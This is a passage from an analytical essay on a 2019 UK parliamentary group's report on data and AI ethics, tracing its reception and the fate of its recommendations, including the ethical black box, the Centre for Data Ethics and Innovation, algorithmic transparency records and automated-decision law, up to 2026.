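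The trade body techUK, whose members include companies that a tougher committee would probably have questioned, opposed a new standalone committee. In its response, which WiredGov published, Sue Daley said that the report raised significant issues that "warrant further discussion" but that all committees should consider privacy and ethics as part of their work. This argument has some merit, because the health committee knows more about hospitals than a data committee would, and other committees might neglect these issues if a specialist one existed. But every committee could already examine them, so techUK was more or less defending the existing arrangement. It also wanted the Centre to report annually to the government, whereas the APPG wanted the Centre to answer to Parliament.

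### The ethical black box

More than a hundred people attended the launch, according to Policy Connect (2019). Marina Jirotka, of the steering group, argued in her speech for an "ethical black box" in technologies that use data and machine learning to make decisions outside direct human control. She meant a recorder like the ones on aircraft. This is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning in recommendation 3, where a "black-box" decision is one that outsiders cannot see into.

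She and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who attended the inquiry's vehicles roundtable, first proposed it in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), a paper for a robotics conference at the University of Surrey. They argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, and that the public was unlikely to trust them without one. Winfield (2017) wrote in a blog post with the same title that it would otherwise be "impossible to properly investigate robot accidents".

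*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what the ethical black box would record on Pepper, a robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. It would store samples from the cameras and microphones, the commands to the motors, the actual position of the joints, the robot's speech and location, and the state of its battery and internet connection. It would also log the main decisions of the robot's AI. As on an aircraft, a rugged unit would protect the time-stamped records, and new data would overwrite the oldest. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. The inventors call the box ethical because they think it would be unethical to do without one, though it would not judge whether the robot had behaved ethically.

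They illustrated the recorder's use with an invented accident. An elderly woman called Rose falls at home, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. A paramedic remembers it wandering aimlessly. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors and had asked aloud for help with the problem, which Rose probably did not understand. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and recommend that it contact an engineer next time. The example shows why witnesses alone might not be enough, though it does not prove that the device would work in a real home.

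Most of the algorithms in the APPG's report have no cameras or joints, so their equivalent of a robot's ethical black box would be a log of the input data, the software version, the result, and what the official did with it. This could be quite cheap, and it would show how often staff overruled the computer, which bears directly on the worry about automation bias. Recording why the software reached a result is more difficult. Even the draft standard for robots, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), makes the field for the robot's decision and its reason optional.

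Privacy is another problem, because a device that stores images and sound from someone's home collects the kind of data the inquiry was concerned about. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed privacy among the questions that needed more research, along with what to record and how often.

It is also unclear who should have access to the recorder's data. In aviation, investigators of major accidents collect evidence to improve safety, and nobody may use it to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, which encourages people to be honest. But a patient with a complaint about an algorithm wants someone to take responsibility, and Jirotka and Winfield had promised that the recorder would help with that too. It may not be possible to use the same records both to encourage honesty and to hold people responsible.

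Policy Connect's press release listed "aircraft-style black boxes in self-driving cars" among the report's measures, but they do not appear in any of the nine recommendations. That is a pity, because the aircraft comparison suits cars much better than student databases. Companies guard such data, though, so a recorder would have helped only if crash investigators also had a right to read it. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the APPG later returned to the idea when it hosted a roundtable on the draft standard.

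### A friendly reception, mostly from friends

Jisc's Phil Richards welcomed the "eye-catching" recommendations, though Jisc was a sponsor of the inquiry. He supported independent data ethics advisory boards for all key policy areas and offered Jisc's help with a framework for education.

Most press coverage seems to have been in the trade press. FE News concentrated on education. The APPG had found inconsistent practice across universities and suggested an advisory board for the sector and a code of ethics that students would help to develop. The headline of the health article *Data trust* attributed the call for a public good test to the "UK", although it came from an informal group and a think tank.

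The government does not appear to have published a reply, and Hansard contains few mentions of the report. The clearest came in April 2023, when Daniel Zeichner, who by then chaired the APPG, told the Commons that the idea of a tough scrutiny committee "still has strong resonance today" (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*, 2023).

Taylor's response mattered more, since much of the work would have fallen to him. He spoke at a follow-up event in July 2019, where he described the Centre's reviews of bias and targeting and called for more public engagement on the use of data. Policy Connect did not record him taking a position on the recommendations there. When the APPG hosted him on 5 February 2020, he agreed with many of them and stressed the importance of a statutory footing, according to Policy Connect (2020). Exactly a year earlier, he had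 told MPs that a statutory footing would make no practical difference. He now said that it would let the Centre inquire into various subjects, and he called the Centre a "meta-regulator", although it could only advise. He may have been polite to his hosts, or he may have changed his mind after a year of relying on other people's cooperation.

Shaw had meanwhile used his election article to ask every party to prioritise legislation for the Centre. When the APPG published its next report sixteen months later, Parliament had still not passed such an Act.

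### "Our Place Our Data", March 2021

The APPG's follow-up inquiry, with Manchester Metropolitan University, looked at how local areas could use data and AI. Tindale and Muirhead concluded that many of the 2019 recommendations "remain outstanding" and blamed Brexit trade talks and the pandemic for the delay. They did not go through the recommendations one by one, so their conclusion is hard to check. They restated seven of them, but covered the Centre's work programme, which included the kitemark and the consent review, in one sentence, which said that others had taken some of it forward.

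They again called for a statutory Centre that would report independently to Parliament, and were encouraged that the government had raised the option in its draft National Data Strategy in 2020. They argued mainly that an Act would protect the Centre from changes of government and let it plan further ahead. They also wanted the Act to require the Centre to work with the regions and nations, but they still did not ask for a power to obtain information.

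One new proposal in "Trust, Transparency and Tech" was a National Data Ethics Council, which would have been a Cabinet committee chaired by a minister, with extra members from local government, industry and universities. The Centre would have supported it through a working group. That role fits badly with the demand for independence, because a body that helps ministers reach decisions is poorly placed to criticise those decisions in front of Parliament.

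Tindale and Muirhead also proposed a requirement to "do no harm", which they compared to the fiduciary duty in finance, an obligation to put the client's interests first. They meant that organisations should use citizens' data only for the citizens' benefit and not for shareholders' gain. That is much stricter than avoiding harm, and it could hardly apply to the police, who often use data about suspects against the suspects' interests. Finance is also a strange model, because one of the harms they wanted to avoid was the finance industry's mis-selling of payment protection insurance.

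Tindale and Muirhead's proposal on procurement was more practical. Contracts for public services that use AI would have to require citizen involvement, as well as testing and monitoring for as long as the product was in use. Policy Connect had mentioned the power of public procurement in its 2019 press release, but it was not among the nine recommendations. Tindale and Muirhead gave the example of South Korea's contact-tracing app, which recorded people's movements in too much detail until the government removed some of the data in response to public surveys. A contract that requires this kind of checking can bind a private supplier without a new Act or a stronger Centre. But the public body would usually have to enforce it, and it would not cover a system that a public body had designed itself, as Ofqual had.

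## What became of the recommendations, 2020 to 2026

By December 2026 ministers had not carried out any of the nine recommendations in full. Five had partly taken effect, usually through work that began elsewhere. The right to explanation got furthest, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people some rights over fully automated decisions. The proposal for an independent Centre made the least progress. Ministers rejected it in 2021 and later broke up the Centre.

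| Recommendation | Position | Instrument and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethical assessment and public consultation | Not done | No general duty; the GDPR's impact assessments (2018) remain |
| 2. Clear information from all providers | Partly done | Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, November 2021, now compulsory in central government; contractors were still outside freedom of information law in 2025 |
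| 3. Right to explanation | Partly done | Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force since February 2026; solely automated decisions only |
| 4. Accountability and redress | Partly done | Duty to handle data protection complaints, same Act, June 2026 |
| 5. Coherent frameworks enforced by sector regulators | Partly done | AI white paper, March 2023: five principles, with no legal duty to apply them |
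| 6. Label, trial guidance and vehicle plate | Partly done | Police guidance on live facial recognition, March 2022; no general label or compulsory plate |
| 7. Review of assumed consent | Apparently not done | None |
| 8. Statutory Centre reporting to Parliament | Not done | Ministers declined, September 2021 |
| 9. Overarching select committee | Not done | None |

Several official bodies agreed with the APPG but did not necessarily get their ideas from it. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, reported on AI in February 2020. It wanted public bodies to disclose their AI systems and tell people how to appeal, and it wanted the Centre put on a statutory footing once the government had clarified the Centre's purpose. The APPG may have added to the pressure for some of the measures in the table, but the government does not seem to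 have cited its report as a reason for any of them.

### The end of the Centre

At first the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation grew, from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021, according to its *Two year review* (2021), and its annual budget rose to £4.5 million in 2021/22. It had published 12 reports by then. An early strategy document from the Centre had called this period its "pre-statutory phase", when it would test how it worked and advise ministers on its future powers.

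In 2020 the UK government's *UK National Data Strategy consultation* asked how statutory status would help the Centre to do its job, which suggested that ministers were still open to granting those powers. Policy Connect supported statutory status in a response that drew on the APPG's work. In May 2021 the Centre was still waiting for a decision, as it mentioned in *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021).

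On 10 September 2021, John Whittingdale, the minister for data, told Parliament that the Centre's existing status was "adequate". Recommendation 8 had called for the Centre to have a statutory footing and to report to Parliament separately from its department. The UK government had no plans for the first "at this time" and would not do the second.

Whittingdale's reason was that the Centre's main role would now be to put the government's own data and AI policy into practice. His argument was consistent, because a team that carries out government policy has little need for independence from the government. But ministers had promised independence to an adviser meant to tell them where they needed to act, and they avoided keeping that promise by giving the adviser different work. The Centre had itself been moving in this direction. Roger Taylor, its outgoing chair, wrote in July 2021 that it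 was working "at an increasingly operational level", mostly in partnerships with public bodies.

A new advisory board took over in 2021 under an interim chair. Its members included Marion Oswald, who had spoken at the APPG's policing roundtable. The board still had an interim chair when it last met, on 5 September 2023, according to minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023). The government was then preparing an international summit on AI safety, and members worried that this would take staff away from work on algorithmic transparency. They also asked Whittingdale, who attended as a guest, how the Centre's work would be supported when the department had so many other AI priorities.

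The board closed four days later. The Next Web's *UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector* (2023) mainly criticised the secrecy, because the government had updated the board's web page in a way that sent no alert to subscribers. "Dismisses" is a little strong, since the minutes describe members reaching the end of their terms, and everyone present knew the meeting was the last. But the government did not replace them, so the Centre lost its only formal source of outside advice.

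In February 2024 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission". The name no longer included the word "ethics", although ministers maintained that the remit was the same. In January 2025 the department divided the unit between three teams, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The work on public services and transparency went to the Government Digital Service, the work on checking AI products went to the AI Opportunities Unit, and the researchers on public attitudes joined the digital inclusion team.

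Ministers have been slightly confused about what is left of the unit. On 20 October 2025 the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that parts of its work were now in the Government Digital Service, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). The next day, in an answer also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the two bodies' functions. He confirmed that the unit had been "disbanded as a distinct directorate". It had about 33 full-time equivalent staff in its last full financial year.

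In July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that the government split its responsibilities between the business and culture departments, while the AI minister works from the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, a think tank, complained that the minister now has duties in two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service. What remains of the Centre is therefore probably spread across at least two departments.

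The APPG had argued that an Act would protect the Centre from changes of government, and later events largely support this. Conservative ministers closed the board and Labour ministers broke up the unit, both without needing a vote in Parliament. An Act would not have guaranteed the Centre's survival, since governments abolish statutory bodies too, but ministers would have had to defend the decision in public. However, the Centre's most useful project for the licence to operate continued after the Centre was broken up.

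### A register of algorithms

That project grew out of the Centre's review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, published in November 2020. The review covered policing, local government, recruitment and financial services. In it, the Centre recommended that the government place a mandatory transparency duty on all public sector organisations that use algorithms with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. Like recommendation 3, the duty would have covered many decisions that an official had signed off. The Centre also recommended that senior managers accept that they remained accountable whether an algorithm or a team of people made the daily decisions, which is close to the APPG's recommendation 4.

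The government responded with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools and how they use them. The first version came out in November 2021. The team behind it wrote for OECD OPSI, an observatory of public sector innovation, that the first six records from the pilots covered central administrations, police forces and regulators. According to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the template has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed tier for experts. Participants in BritainThinks' study had arrived at more or less the same design.

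At first the standard was voluntary. Ministers announced in February 2024 that government departments would have to use it, but in November the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the announcement. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, dates the requirement itself to 2025 and says that it covers central departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers). By the end of 2025, departments had met a target to publish records of all the relevant tools they had identified by March. The total number of published records had reached 125 by April 2026.

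The 125 records are a real advance on 2019, when the APPG had to rely on Liberty's research to find out how many police forces used predictive analytics. But departments identify their own tools, so it is hard to tell how complete the register is. The requirement is also government policy rather than law, so a patient or claimant cannot enforce it, and it applies only to central government. Publishing records is optional for NHS trusts, police forces, councils and universities, the services that the APPG spent most of its inquiry discussing.

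Transparency rules cover private contractors only indirectly. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* covers tools that a public body buys as well as those it builds, so a department should record a supplier's software. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to extend the Freedom of Information Act to companies that provide public services, for information about those contracts, but a year into government it had not done so. Ministers may not need a new Act, because the existing one lets them add contractors by order.

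### What people can now find out about a decision

The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published guidance on explaining AI decisions in May 2020. It went well beyond a list of factors, because an organisation might also need to explain the reasons for a decision, who was responsible for it, what data it used, and what the organisation had done about fairness, safety and the wider impact. The guidance also covered decisions in which AI only assisted a person. It was not binding, and it did not result from the APPG's report, because the government had commissioned the work in 2018.

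The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced binding rules on automated decisions, replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by computer alone, which the old article allowed in only a few cases. Restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026).

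Whether this amounts to a right to explanation depends on what "information about decisions" means, which the Act does not define. The ICO interprets the phrase broadly in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published in March. Under the draft, people should learn "the specific aspects of their case that influenced" the decision, and a copy of the general privacy notice is not enough, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026). This is very close to what the APPG asked for in recommendation 3. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Arnold & Porter, in *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), expects it in 2027.

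The main weakness remains that the safeguards apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. This wording is better than "solely", because having an official click a button is less likely to be enough to avoid the safeguards. In its draft, the ICO asks for an active review before the decision takes effect. Under that test, Ofqual would have found it harder to argue that its A-level model was not automated, because teachers supplied the rankings but nobody reviewed each student's grade after the model had calculated it. However, the Act lets ministers define meaningful involvement by regulation, with Parliament's approval, so a future government could loosen the test.

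If an official properly considers a computer's recommendation, the person affected gets none of the new safeguards, even when the recommendation largely determined the decision. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) suggests that an older rule could help. Since a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, public authorities have had to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI system should therefore find out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

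This is a sensible reading of the rule, but it may not achieve much. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, a test they confirmed in a dispute over where to rebury Richard III. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI, while Huq thinks it can adapt. Either way, someone would have to know that the authority had used AI and then take it to court. Recommendation 3 would have required the provider to give them an explanation.

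The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the police more discretion over automated decisions. They have to provide safeguards only for decisions with an adverse effect, and they can withhold those safeguards to avoid prejudicing an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision does not count as entirely automated if a person had the opportunity to influence it, even if they did not use it.

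The same Act made some progress on redress. Since June 2026 organisations have had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. This sets a deadline for organisations, which recommendation 4 did not, but it does not create an independent appeal against decisions made using the data.

Nobody seems to have taken up the APPG's idea of reviewing assumed consent. Parliament instead made it easier to use data without consent. The 2025 Act lets organisations outside the public sector share personal data for listed purposes, such as safeguarding and detecting crime, without weighing the person's interests in each case. Parliament made this change without the public debate that the APPG wanted.

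There is some evidence that the public would prefer firmer rules. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 percent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent about two years earlier.

### Driverless cars and police cameras

Self-driving vehicles are the one area in which Parliament has passed a dedicated law. The Centre worked with the government's unit for automated vehicles on the ethics of the new rules, and in August 2022 it published a report recommending clear labels on the vehicles and better recording and sharing of data. In a survey led by Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who also advised the Centre, 87 percent of the British public agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself.

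The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not require such a label. It lets ministers reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles that are authorised to drive themselves, mainly to stop manufacturers from misleading buyers, so a pedestrian may still see nothing unusual about the car. The Act does more about data, because regulators can demand information from the companies responsible for the vehicles and special inspectors can investigate incidents. As in aviation, the inspectors aim to learn from an accident rather than establish blame. This is fairly close to what Jirotka wanted from the ethical black box, but the Act was mainly based on a long review that the Law Commissions, the official bodies that propose legal reforms, started in 2018. In June 2025 ministers said they would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

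Progress on policing has been slower and was first prompted by a court case. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, issued national guidance on the technology in March 2022. Police chiefs agreed a set of principles for AI in 2023. Both were steps towards the guidance the APPG had requested in recommendation 6, although the police, rather than the Centre, produced them.

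In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework for facial recognition, which suggests that it no longer thought guidance was enough. Nine months later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights were still concerned about the scanning of faces in public places without consent. They were also concerned about the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

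### Parliament's scrutiny and the fate of the APPG

Parliament never created a select committee for data. Several committees have worked on AI, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, including the Commons science committee and a Lords committee on AI in weapons. This is roughly what techUK wanted in 2019. techUK's argument has weakened since the 2026 reorganisation, because most Commons committees each follow one department, and responsibility for AI and public data is now divided between several departments.

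The joint committee, which has a wide remit, held ten evidence sessions for its own inquiry and received more than 70 written submissions, over twice as many as the APPG. Ministers have to respond to the inquiry. It found many of the same problems as the APPG, including people not knowing that AI is affecting them and a "patchy and confused" set of laws, but it proposed a tougher remedy. The APPG wanted existing regulators to enforce a common framework. The Centre argued in 2021 that supporting those regulators would be better than setting up one new regulator for all uses of AI, and the government's 2023 white paper took much the same approach. The joint committee concluded that this approach had left gaps, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

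The joint committee also questioned whether the burden should fall on service providers, as it would have under the licence to operate. It thought that technology companies already find it too easy to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot faults. A hospital trust that must explain a decision can do little if its supplier will not tell it how the software works.

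By the time of this argument, the APPG no longer existed, at least under its old name. According to Parallel Parliament, it was last registered on 30 May 2024, the day Parliament was dissolved for the general election, and was missing from the register in January 2025. Lack of money does not seem to have been the reason, since six organisations, including Jisc, ACCA and Microsoft, had agreed to fund a secretariat worth £75,001 for the year from February 2024.

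Some of the group's officers continued the work separately. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI authority. In 2024 Lord Clement-Jones introduced one that would have required public authorities to assess their algorithmic systems and publish details of them, which was similar to the report's licence to operate. Neither bill became law. Both men had other reasons to care about AI, so their bills are only weak evidence of the report's influence.

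Lee Rowley, one of the inquiry's two co-chairs, lost his seat in 2024. The other, Darren Jones, joined the new Labour government. He was chief secretary to the Treasury when the government broke up the Centre, which he had earlier tried to establish in law. In 2025 he became a senior Cabinet Office minister and took charge of the government's plans for digital identity, one of the largest proposed uses of personal data in British public services.
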